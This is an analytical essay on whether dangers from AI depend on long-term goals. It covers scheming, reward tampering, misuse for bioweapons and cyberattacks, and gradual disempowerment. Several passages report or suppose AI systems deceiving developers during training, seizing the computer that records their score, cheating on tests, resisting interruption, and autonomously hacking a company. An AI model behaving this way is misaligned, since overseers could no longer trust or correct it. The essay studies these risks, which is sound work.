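Grace concluded that danger of this kind requires long-term goals. Her example is a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them, and so shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in getting better at chess. She could imagine a world full of AI systems like this, which are smarter than people but busy with near-term matters and have no incentive for large schemes. Bales and colleagues similarly point out that an AI that wants to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants, but if its only goal is a proof by three o'clock, hiring them would probably take too long.

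The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave a different reason for optimism in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take over it by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argued that greater intelligence gives less of an advantage as plans get longer, because events in a world of many interacting people are hard to predict and, beyond some point, more computing power adds very little foresight. Grace makes a similar point about chaotic systems. She expects that AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

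Barak and Edelman also argued that people facing an AI with long-term goals could use AI systems with short-term goals to write code, design equipment or look for security flaws. The AI would have to beat people equipped with these tools, and its main remaining advantage would be in long-range planning, where Barak and Edelman thought extra intelligence would help least. They suggested that people might even be able to extract capable short-term components from systems trained for long-term aims.

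This is a good argument against the worry that an AI will win by foreseeing everyone's moves for the next decade, but a weaker one against the worry that an AI will gather power because it can't foresee them. Nobody needs a detailed forecast to expect that money, computers and allies will be useful in ten years, and uncertainty is one of the main reasons people save. Barak and Edelman showed why a long planning horizon may be less useful than it seems, but a system with a modest planning horizon and a long goal horizon would still have reason to accumulate resources. Their argument also assumes that the short-term tools are trustworthy.

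### A day may be long enough

Shah doubted that AI would need long-term goals, but he did not think short-term ones were safe. He imagined a person deciding each morning what an AI should do, and the AI planning only for that day. Such a system could be extremely powerful without being goal-directed over the long term, but he wrote that very powerful optimisation over a day "seems probably unsafe".

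The break-even calculation suggests why a system whose goals reach only to the end of the day could still be dangerous. At one decision a second, a day contains 86,400 steps. If the system can break into a data centre in ten minutes and use it for the remaining hours, the intrusion may well be the best way to finish the day's work. The system would also have reason to stop anyone who tried to interrupt it before evening. It would have no reason to keep the data centre overnight or to influence the instructions it will get tomorrow. This makes the system safer by ruling out a gradual accumulation of power over many days, but it doesn't limit the damage the system might do by evening or how long the effects could last.

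Something similar could happen in training. Developers train many systems by scoring what they do over a limited stretch of activity, called an episode, and a system may find unintended ways to score well. Bales and colleagues describe one that, in a boat-racing video game, steered in circles to collect points instead of winning the race. That behaviour affected only the game, but a more capable system might take control of the computer that records its score.

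Suppose the system earns 0.5 units of reward a step for honest work and would earn 1 with a corrupted score. If gaining access to the scoring computer means giving up 10 units, then, as before, the attack yields more reward overall when more than 20 steps of the episode remain. The system then has a reason to keep people away from the computer until the episode ends. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that, given certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the process that supplies its reward.

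Whether trained systems care about their score at all is uncertain. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. That shows a model exploiting flaws in a test, but the model could have learned this as a habit, without having any goal that concerns the score. It does show that restricting a system to short tasks is not enough to make it pursue them as intended. (Some researchers work on training methods that keep goal horizons short, and these would have to deal with this problem as well.)

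### Goals that reach past the episode

Short-term goals make one kind of deception much less likely. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the researcher Joe Carlsmith calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it concerns what happens after the episode ends. He defines an episode as the period over which training actively pushes the system to improve its results, which may differ from the period the developers have in mind. If they score each of a chatbot's conversations separately but also reward it when users come back the following week, the episode is at least a week long.

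A system in training might want to bring about some outcome next year and understand that developers will change it if they discover this. If it pursues the outcome openly, training will probably remove the goal. If it does what the developers want, it may keep the goal and later receive more freedom to act on it. The system therefore has a reason to behave well in training, giving up something now for a benefit that comes after the episode has ended. Carlsmith calls a system that behaves well for this reason a schemer.

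A system that cares only about its score in the present episode has no reason to make that investment, because all the returns would come too late to matter to it. It may still lie or cheat to get a better score, but developers can check for this by giving it what looks like a safe opportunity to cheat. A schemer that suspects a test will turn the opportunity down, as an honest system would, so developers can't tell the two apart this way. Carlsmith considered schemers especially worrying because their good behaviour is poor evidence of what they will do later.

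A system with a beyond-episode goal is a schemer only if it also knows that it is in training and expects that behaving well there will help it gain power later. That expectation could be wrong. For instance, training might change the system's goal anyway, and then its good behaviour would not have served the original goal.

A goal doesn't have to reach very far ahead to be a concern. If a training episode lasts an hour, even a goal about tomorrow extends beyond it and could give a system reason to deceive its developers. A system that cares about nothing beyond the episode could still have months to use any power it gained if the episode lasts a year.

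## Which other reasons for concern do not need a goal-directed AI?

AI systems might never pursue long-term goals of their own, yet still become far more capable than people, finish very long tasks and do whatever their users ask. If an argument for worrying about AI still works in that case, it doesn't depend on the premise that Shah doubted.

This section tests six arguments that the researcher Richard Ngo heard at a conference and listed in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He had previously seen them as facets of one idea, but had come to think that a person could believe any one of them without the others. He didn't necessarily endorse them himself. The fifth argument covers both misuse and accidents, and the sixth has a weak and a strong version, so each takes up two rows here.

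| Argument | In brief | Does it need AI with long-term goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous maximisers | A superintelligent AI maximises the wrong thing and takes control in order to do so | Needs it |
| Target loading | Nobody knows how to make an AI pursue the goal they intend | Needs it, though unreliable behaviour remains |
| Prosaic alignment | Competition hands the economy to AI systems that people can't correct | Made worse by it |
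| Human safety | No person or group would use enormous power well for long enough | Independent |
| Misuse | People use AI to make weapons, attack computers or seize power | Independent |
| Accidents | AI systems make disastrous mistakes in critical work | Independent |
| Large impacts (weak version) | AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did | Independent |
| Large impacts (strong version) | Entities more intelligent than humans will control humanity's future | Needs it |

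An argument can pass the test for independence and still describe a danger that is small or easy to prevent. Some people would reject the test itself. MIRI's researchers, for instance, would doubt that a vastly superhuman AI without goals is possible. That objection matters less for dangers that need only modest capabilities, such as misuse and accidents.

### What falls away without long-term goals

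The argument about maximisers adds to the Misspecified Goal argument the claim that the AI improves too quickly for anyone to notice and correct the error in its goal. Without long-term goals, the AI has no reason to seize control. Even if AI systems do have goals, the argument could fail because the claim about speed is wrong. Ngo noted that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano both doubted that AI would improve so abruptly.

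Target loading is close to what MIRI calls inner alignment, and part of the problem remains even when an AI has no long-term goals. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that learned, in a simulated world, to collect apples and avoid monsters. It picked up shields for protection, and kept picking them up in places that had no monsters. Training had produced the wrong behaviour, but this only wasted effort, since the AI had no reason to resist anyone who tried to change the habit. Without long-term goals, a system whose target loading fails behaves oddly in unfamiliar situations, and how dangerous that is depends on the work people have given it.

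The strong version of the large-impacts argument relies on an analogy with humans, who control much of the world because of their intelligence. By the same reasoning, something much more intelligent should end up controlling humanity's future unless people find a reliable way to prevent it. But humans used their intelligence to change the world because there were things they wanted. For example, they cleared forests because they wanted farmland. An AI that wanted nothing would have no such reason to change the world, even if it were far more intelligent than any human.

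Prosaic alignment, an argument Ngo took from Christiano, is harder to classify. "Prosaic" AI is AI built without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence. In this argument, such systems soon earn most of the money and run the most important companies. A company that slows down to check that its AI shares its values loses to one that doesn't. Eventually the systems' decisions become too complex for people to evaluate, and most of the future's resources go to AI systems that don't prioritise human values.

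Only that last step clearly needs AI systems with aims of their own. Without it, people would still feel pressure to keep up with competitors and have difficulty checking complicated decisions, which may be enough for them to lose their influence slowly. As Ngo pointed out, AI systems that are each faithful to some group of humans can also still end up fighting, because those groups want different things. Long-term goals would make all this worse by giving the systems a reason to resist correction.

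Ngo later came to see these arguments, including those about maximisers and prosaic alignment, as aspects of a single argument about humans becoming the second most capable species.

### Biological weapons

Misuse does not need a goal-directed AI because the goal comes from a person. An AI with no aims can still help somebody who wants to kill people. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, and that the more immediate danger is AI making such projects easier for humans.

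Successful biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this partly to the small overlap between people who want to carry one out and people with the expertise and resources to do it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that AI will supply the expertise.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. If one person in a million would release a lethal virus given the means, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to willingness, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If AI raised the share of people with the skill to one in 1,000, the expected number would be 8.

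*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

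Four of the people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 percent). This is only somewhat reassuring, because the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The chance was that low because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial (about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without).

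The partial results favoured the group with AI, which did better at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence as a whole, the upper end of the interval was 2.35. Even that increase would raise the 0.08 in the invented example only to about 0.19, far below 8.

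But the trial didn't test the most dangerous case, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating its result as an estimate of the worst-case risk. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and the models they used are now out of date. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials, which made their work easier than an attacker's.

The models may have helped so little because laboratory work needs practical skill that people can't get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another possible reason is bad advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models were frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. More accurate models would give better advice, but they wouldn't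 remove the need for practical skill.

AI already makes a large difference to work on a screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study of eight sets of digital tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology, while novices with AI scored 28 percent and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices may have scored lower than these models because they used older ones, but they may also have been unable to ask the right questions or recognise the right answers.

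Some written tests have found no clear effect. In 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported on 100 people who answered questions with or without GPT-4. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with one of two AI models. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. But the trial had few participants and one significant outlier, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

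AI tools that design biological molecules are an even clearer case of danger without goals. They take a request and return a sequence, with nothing like a long-term plan. Researchers have used one to generate a heavily modified virus, which infects bacteria rather than people, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3 percent of which had any safeguards.

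There is also some evidence about real attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. Enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek account of that newspaper's reporting, adds that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. It also quotes the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools for combat operations and to design explosive devices, according to the Irish Times's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This is serious misuse, but explosives, unlike some pathogens, can't spread from person to person.

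### Cyberattacks

The evidence that people misuse AI is stronger for computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with humans involved only in critical decisions.

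The report, whose evidence ended in December 2025, identified no real attack that an AI had carried out from start to finish, and described AI systems as too unreliable over long sequences of steps. That is no longer much reassurance, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company, as the Irish Times reported. Since the models acted autonomously, the attack wasn't misuse in the ordinary sense. But a person who wanted such an attack could use the same abilities, whatever the models' own aims.

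It is uncertain how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. A tool that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair the software, and nobody yet knows which side gains more. A rise in recorded attacks could mean that AI is helping attackers, or that defenders have become better at noticing attacks. Defenders have one lasting disadvantage, because a hospital or power company needs to know that an AI security tool is reliable before depending on it, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can try again.

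### Seizing power with obedient AI

Ngo also worried that leaders could use AI to establish a very stable totalitarian state, with automated surveillance and enforcement. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or join a coup. If AI systems did this work, the dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate. The systems wouldn't need any ambitions of their own, and the dictator would be safer the more reliably they obeyed.

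An obedient AI can therefore still be dangerous. Shah's assistant, which takes its goals from its user, has no reason to resist that user, but it could help them take power from everyone else. Bales and colleagues note in passing that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. The argument would then not depend on instrumental convergence, because the systems would already have power as a goal.

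A small group could also gain power less openly, by tampering with an AI while developers are building it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways of doing this. A backdoor makes the AI behave in a particular way when it meets a trigger, and a hidden objective covertly guides its behaviour all the time. If governments and companies relied on such an AI, the people who had tampered with it could influence all of them at once. A backdoor doesn't require a goal-directed AI, because it needs only a fixed response to a trigger, but a lasting hidden objective might itself count as a long-term goal.

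There is much less evidence here than for weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that tampering would work in practice, and some experts believe that ordinary security measures will prevent it. No experiment can show how stable an automated dictatorship would be. The argument that it would be stable rests mostly on reasoning about why past dictatorships failed, and on the assumption that AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate brought them down.

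### Mistakes in critical work

Accidents can happen without a malicious user or an AI with aims. Ngo imagined people trusting AI with an enormous project, such as altering the climate to prevent global warming, without checking it thoroughly. A software bug could then cause a catastrophe.

The accidents so far have been much smaller. AI systems have invented legal precedents that lawyers then cited in court, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Self-driving cars have killed pedestrians. Bales and colleagues call such outcomes tragic but not catastrophic, and they think AI systems would need much more power over the world to cause a catastrophe. People may give AI systems that power, for instance if armed forces hand over control of their drones.

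According to the report, AI systems had generally become more reliable since the previous edition, and companies were using them much more as a result. The total number of mistakes can still rise when this happens. If a system makes half as many mistakes per task but people give it four times as many tasks, the total doubles. People also have less time to catch an error when a system acts on its own than when it only writes an answer for somebody to read.

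Having AI systems check each other helps less than one might expect. Suppose one system misses a dangerous fault once in 100 cases, and a second, equally good system checks its work. If their errors are independent, both will miss the fault only once in 10,000 cases. But if they run on the same underlying model and fail on the same cases, both will still miss it once in 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this possibility of correlated failure, but notes that there is little evidence of it so far in systems in use.

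A faulty AI doesn't try to hide its fault or stop people from repairing it, as an AI with a long-term goal might. A hospital that discovers its AI is recommending the wrong doses can switch it off the same day. So an accident is most likely to become a catastrophe when the damage is done before anyone notices, or when people depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. Both could happen if AI is used in a project to cool the planet or to control weapons.

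AI could also contribute to accidents that humans cause. If it speeds up science, people may invent dangerous technologies faster than they learn to handle them, and one of those technologies could be destructive in a way nobody foresaw.

### Would people use the power well?

Wei Dai would still worry about AI systems that made no mistakes and did exactly what their owners wanted, even if none of the owners were malicious. He thinks humans are not generally safe agents. We know roughly how people behave in ordinary circumstances, but AI could give them far more power or change their surroundings so quickly that their usual good sense no longer helps them. Ngo called this the human safety problem.

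One version is the familiar claim that power corrupts, but Ngo thought there was a stronger one. It is usually reasonable to treat people as having values and acting on them, but this stops working in extreme situations, such as addiction or a moral dilemma unlike any they have faced before. Ngo thought that if somebody's brain ran for a billion years, their values would very likely change in ways the original person would reject. Replacing the individual with a committee might reduce the variation, but he didn't think any known institution was much safer over such a long time, since even democracy has no record of lasting for thousands of years.

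Ngo used an example to distinguish the human safety problem from misuse. If a few benevolent and wise people controlled the world, with an AI that carried out their practical commands, ordinary malice and carelessness might no longer be a problem. The human safety problem would remain, because even these people might go wrong if they held so much power for long enough.

Wei Dai raised the problem partly as an objection to the hope that AI without goals would be safer. He argued that its designers would still have to solve many of the same philosophical problems about what is good and how to find out. They might also be less willing to try, because they could blame users for a bad outcome. He thought these questions are hard, and that a good long-term future depends on answering many of them correctly.

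AI could also make people worse at answering moral questions. Wei Dai worried that AI systems might come up with moral arguments that are wrong but psychologically convincing. This could happen without any system planning it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give high ratings to answers that flatter or persuade them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that models become about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. If that continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5.4 points, which is measurable but not enormous. Researchers still don't know whether AI is as good at persuading people of false things as of true ones.

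The human safety problem may not have much to do with AI. Kings and dictators had it too, and Ngo later stopped thinking of it as an AI safety problem. He had already suggested that it might be possible to postpone it until civilisation was more stable, and that AI might help people keep their values from drifting. But postponing it would work only if no person or group gained a permanent hold on power in the meantime, so the near-term question of who controls the most capable systems seems more urgent than what might happen to a mind over a billion years.

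### Does all of this count as "AI risk"?

Some researchers use "AI risk" only for technical accidents in which an AI pursues goals that are not ours. By that definition, misuse and the human safety problem are not AI risks, however dangerous they may be.

Shah used the phrase this way in a newsletter title, which suggested that "AI risk" might be solved without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. Wei Dai objected that the title should have said "some forms of AI risk". Shah answered that he was optimistic about the other dangers too, though he had recently become less so about competitive races. He said he was trying to use the phrase as his readers would understand it. As evidence, he cited AI Impacts' interviews with four people sceptical of AI risk, all of whom had argued against the idea of an AI working against humans. Wei Dai thought the interviewer's questions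 or the interviewees' specialities might explain that.

Another participant defended the narrow meaning because he feared that a broad one would turn "AI risk" into a buzzword and make AI researchers distrust the field. Wei Dai replied that the broad meaning was older, since the writer Luke Muehlhauser had defined the phrase years earlier as the risk that AI causes human extinction. Dai also thought there was no clear line between accidents and misuse. If an AI persuades someone of a bad moral argument, and that person then orders the AI to do something terrible, the result could count as either. The other participant said the historical argument had mostly convinced him.

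The broad meaning seems better for deciding what to work on. If "AI risk" refers only to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, then long-term goal-directed behaviour is the main source of AI risk more or less by definition, and no evidence about biology or computer security could show otherwise. The narrow meaning is legitimate when a writer states it openly. Bales and colleagues, for example, limit their review to risks from AI systems themselves, and say they aren't claiming that the risks from human error or misuse are smaller.

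### A large effect that may be hard to steer

The weak version of the large-impacts argument makes the fewest assumptions. If AI will matter at least as much as the industrial revolution, it will affect the long-term future, and learning how to direct that effect could be very valuable. The argument applies whether AI systems turn out to be goal-directed agents, obedient assistants or something nobody has thought of yet.

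The researcher Ben Garfinkel identified a gap in the argument that work on AI safety is important because AI will have a large effect. The work is important only if there is also a feasible way to improve that effect, and there may have been none in the case of the industrial revolution. Even if someone in 1780 had correctly foreseen factories, railways and the growth of cities, it is unclear what they could have done to make the world better two centuries later.

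The value of working on something is roughly the amount at stake multiplied by how much the work raises the chance of a good outcome. If 1,000 units are at stake and a year's work raises the chance by 0.001 percentage points, the work is worth 0.01 units. If 10 units are at stake and a year's work raises the chance by 1 percentage point, the work is worth 0.1 units, ten times as much.

Ngo guessed that AI would be easier to steer than the industrial revolution was. He expected AI to develop faster and so to concentrate power among fewer people during the transition. Anyone who could influence those people would then have more influence over the result. But this concentration would also make it easier for a small group to seize power, and rapid change would leave everyone else less time to work out what to do.

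The gap is smaller when an argument describes a particular danger, because it may be clear where to intervene. For biological weapons, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen the orders they receive. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science report that Homeland Security Newswire summarised.

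## Can people lose control to AI that has no long-term goals?

People have lost control of AI when they can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do. In the usual account, an AI overrides people to achieve a goal, but people can also lose control of a process that nobody directs. For example, fishing fleets have depleted stocks that every crew would have preferred to preserve, because any boat that held back left more fish for the others. Several researchers think something similar could happen with AI, though they disagree about how much the AI systems' own goals would contribute.

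### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described two ways AI could lead to catastrophe without the sudden takeover by a malicious machine that people tend to imagine. In both, nobody has solved "intent alignment", the problem of making an AI try to do what its operators want.

In the first, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, and their other goals lose out. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

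Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month, of which victims report 600. The city gives an AI system the job of lowering the number of reports, and the system tries changes and keeps whichever lowers reports most. One change prevents 50 crimes, which lowers reports by about 30. Another makes the reporting form so tedious that half the people filling it in give up, which lowers reports by 300, so the system keeps that change.

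People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Christiano expected this to work for a while, until the systems became too complex for people to repair by reasoning. Repairs would then also have to be found by trial and error, judged by another measure. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors who tried to do good with their money would have advisers who only made them feel that they had. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People would get richer for a time, so they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

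None of this requires an AI with long-term goals. The system in the example does have to optimise the monthly figure, but it needn't look more than a month ahead or understand why the form keeps that figure low. It could come to resist reform in the same way. If residents campaign for a simpler form and the system can influence what they read, trial and error will favour messages that quieten the campaign, because a simpler form would raise next month's figure.

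The claim that people won't be able to keep up is the weaker part of the story. People already know that targets distort behaviour, and they could use AI to look for the distortions. Christiano's pessimism depends on AI remaining much better at hitting targets than at judging whether they are the right ones. He expects this because trial and error works best where results are easy to measure, but he gives no evidence about how large the gap will be.

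### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's other story does require AI to have long-term goals, at least in its most dangerous form. Developers train AI by testing many ways it could behave and keeping those that score well. Some of these behaviours may come from systems that seek influence and understand their situation. Such a system would also score well, because doing what the developers want is a good way to gain influence, so the developers would unknowingly select for it.

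Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few would match what developers intended. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to do better in training by seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

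At first these systems would be useful. Occasionally one might fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, so many might stop cooperating at once that people couldn't recover. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might issue an order one day and find that nothing happens, and that their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

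To cooperate for years and then stop, a system needs a goal that extends beyond the training episode, as Carlsmith's schemers have. Without long-term goals, influence-seeking behaviour could still spread because it scores well. But the system wouldn't hold back until people were less able to stop it, so they would have a better chance of seeing the behaviour early.

Christiano used "influence-seeking" broadly, though. His examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, and he thought the reasoning behind such behaviour could be spread across an economy of interacting systems. Such an economy could tend to expand even if no single AI in it had that goal.

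### Production that runs on whoever is available

Andrew Critch developed this possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He defined a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one friend away from the restaurant than stopping that friend alone.

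His main example is a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Software firms sell an AI tool that can do most of a manager's job.
2. Companies that use it make faster and better deals, so the others must adopt it or fall behind.
3. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, until together they can build almost anything without human workers.
4. They produce so much so cheaply that courts and regulators can't easily show that anyone has suffered harm.
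5. People eventually realise that the companies aren't preserving what humans need to live, but by then they depend on the companies and can't shut them down.
6. Farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't gradually run out.

Critch then changed the details. In one version, AI replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep pace with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. Both versions end the same way because the pressure to produce remains. If Critch is right, correcting or closing one company wouldn't help much, since another would take its place.

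The story leaves out why the companies' owners tolerate this, and Christiano raised this omission in the discussion that followed. A company whose AI chief executive served its shareholders would also automate, trade and grow, but it would then use its wealth for the shareholders, who presumably want to survive. He asked why such an executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

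Critch answered that the board would have told it not to. Regular meetings keep the AI close to what the board wants, but they also slow the company down, and the boards of competing companies are cutting theirs. Each board wishes the others would stop, and none can arrange it. Small errors then build up. An AI that makes the right decision 9,999 times in 10,000 has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a mistake. (This matters a good deal less if somebody corrects the mistakes, which is what the meetings were for.)

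Christiano was not persuaded. He saw an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want as a standard case of misalignment. He also doubted that competition would put decent companies at a severe disadvantage. If one owner saves 95 percent of their income while everyone else saves 99 percent, he estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to savings, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the owner could spend five times as much of their income as everyone else and still be enormously richer than before.

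This is a strong reply to the idea that competition must eliminate anyone who spends resources on humans. It is weaker if that spending is a disadvantage early on, when a small lead could decide a war or give one country lasting control. Critch thought the early advantage of neglecting human values could be substantial. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction this century from rival cultures gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single AI-powered force.

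### When states and firms no longer need people

Critch began with competition between companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, began with a different question, which is why institutions serve people at all. They called the danger "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

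1. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy.
2. Institutions also serve people because they can't run without them. A state needs taxpayers and officials, and a firm needs workers and customers.
3. As AI takes over human labour and thinking, institutions need people less, and deliberate steering becomes less effective too.
4. Institutions already have some incentives to act against people's interests, and AI lets them follow those incentives more efficiently.
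5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and changes in culture affect what people buy and how they vote.
6. People eventually lose so much influence that they can't get it back.

People could lose control in this way without any AI wanting power at any step. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss as an existential catastrophe because it would be permanent.

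Taxes show how step 2 could fail. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from people's work and spending. It spends 30 on schools. If it closed them, let's say people's earnings would eventually halve. After automation, the state collects 300 units, almost all of it from automated firms:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's work and spending | 80 | 6 |
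| Tax from firms | 20 | 294 |
| Tax on people lost in a month-long general strike | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Saved each year by closing the schools | 30 | 30 |
| Tax on people lost each year if their earnings halve | 40 | 3 |

Before automation, even a completely selfish government would keep the schools open, because closing them would save 30 units but eventually cost 40. After automation, it would gain 27 units by closing them. Automation also makes strikes less effective. A strike that cost the state almost 7 percent of its annual revenue before automation costs it less than 0.2 percent afterwards.

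The state could easily afford to be generous, since schools used to take 30 percent of its revenue and now take 10 percent. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still looks after its citizens, so having another source of money doesn't by itself make a state turn against its people. But Norway also needs Norwegians to work, teach and staff the police, and the state in the example doesn't. Its citizens are left mainly with their votes, which matter only if whoever runs the ministries and the police acts on the election result.

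David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described what politics might then be like in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If people's only income came from the state, they could get richer only by persuading it to pay their group more. Many would become something like full-time activists. They might also have to compete with artificial beings. The resources that support one person could run perhaps millions of virtual minds that seemed more sympathetic and morally better, so supporting a "legacy human" might come to look irresponsible.

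That last idea is much more speculative than the arithmetic about taxes, and even the arithmetic shows only that a government would lose one reason to look after its citizens. Officials may have other reasons, including law, habit and affection for their own families, but nobody knows how well those reasons alone would protect citizens.

### Wouldn't a loyal AI warn people?

Many critics think these stories assume misaligned AI after all, because people with AI systems that truly served them could ask where the present arrangements would lead. These systems would tell them that they were about to lose control, and help them agree on something better.

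The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument against Critch's scenarios. He pointed out that the United States, its main allies and China account for a large share of the world economy, and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. Their governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that they and everyone they knew were likely to die. The leading powers would be few enough to negotiate a slowdown and rich enough to afford it, much as they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small countries or firms match the great powers. Since 2025, critics of the gradual disempowerment argument have made much the same objection as Shulman.

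According to a summary by Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Duvenaud thinks people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent.

The two sides often mean different things by "aligned". An AI that does what its developer or owner wants could still run the tax office in the example, or advise the government to close the schools. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument usually mean this kind of alignment, and say it would not prevent the problem. An AI that did what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought could not do either of these things, but calling an AI aligned in this sense already assumes that the problem has been solved.

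They also doubt that warnings would be enough. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, but governments have responded too slowly. An AI might tell a citizen that the government needs sweeping reform and then decline to help with anything that could destabilise it. Or an honest AI might offer to build its owner a more capable successor, and admit that the successor has only a 90 percent chance of being loyal. An owner with competitors might well accept. If each successor made a similar offer, the chance that all of them were loyal would fall below half after seven rounds.

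The comparison with climate change isn't perfect, because the harm from emissions is spread over many countries and decades, while Shulman's leaders would be saving their own lives. But a slow loss of influence might look more like climate change than like an approaching nuclear war, because no single year's automation would kill anyone by itself and each step would make somebody richer.

Much depends on whom the AI systems serve. One critic who expected alignment to solve the problem still agreed that people would be in trouble if every AI served some institution's stated mission. The objection is strongest if ordinary people have capable AI systems of their own and receive the warning while they still have votes, property or labour to act on it with. If the best systems belong to ministries and large firms, most people could lose their influence even if every system is perfectly loyal to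 its owner. That outcome comes close to a small group deliberately seizing power, though it isn't misalignment in the usual sense.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects instead that handing decisions to AI needn't be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might govern better and even give them more effective control over their circumstances, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. The post also suggests that society could deal with problems as they arise, and estimates that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. This estimate is a guess. Duvenaud's much more pessimistic figure is also a guess, and it covers more than gradual disempowerment.

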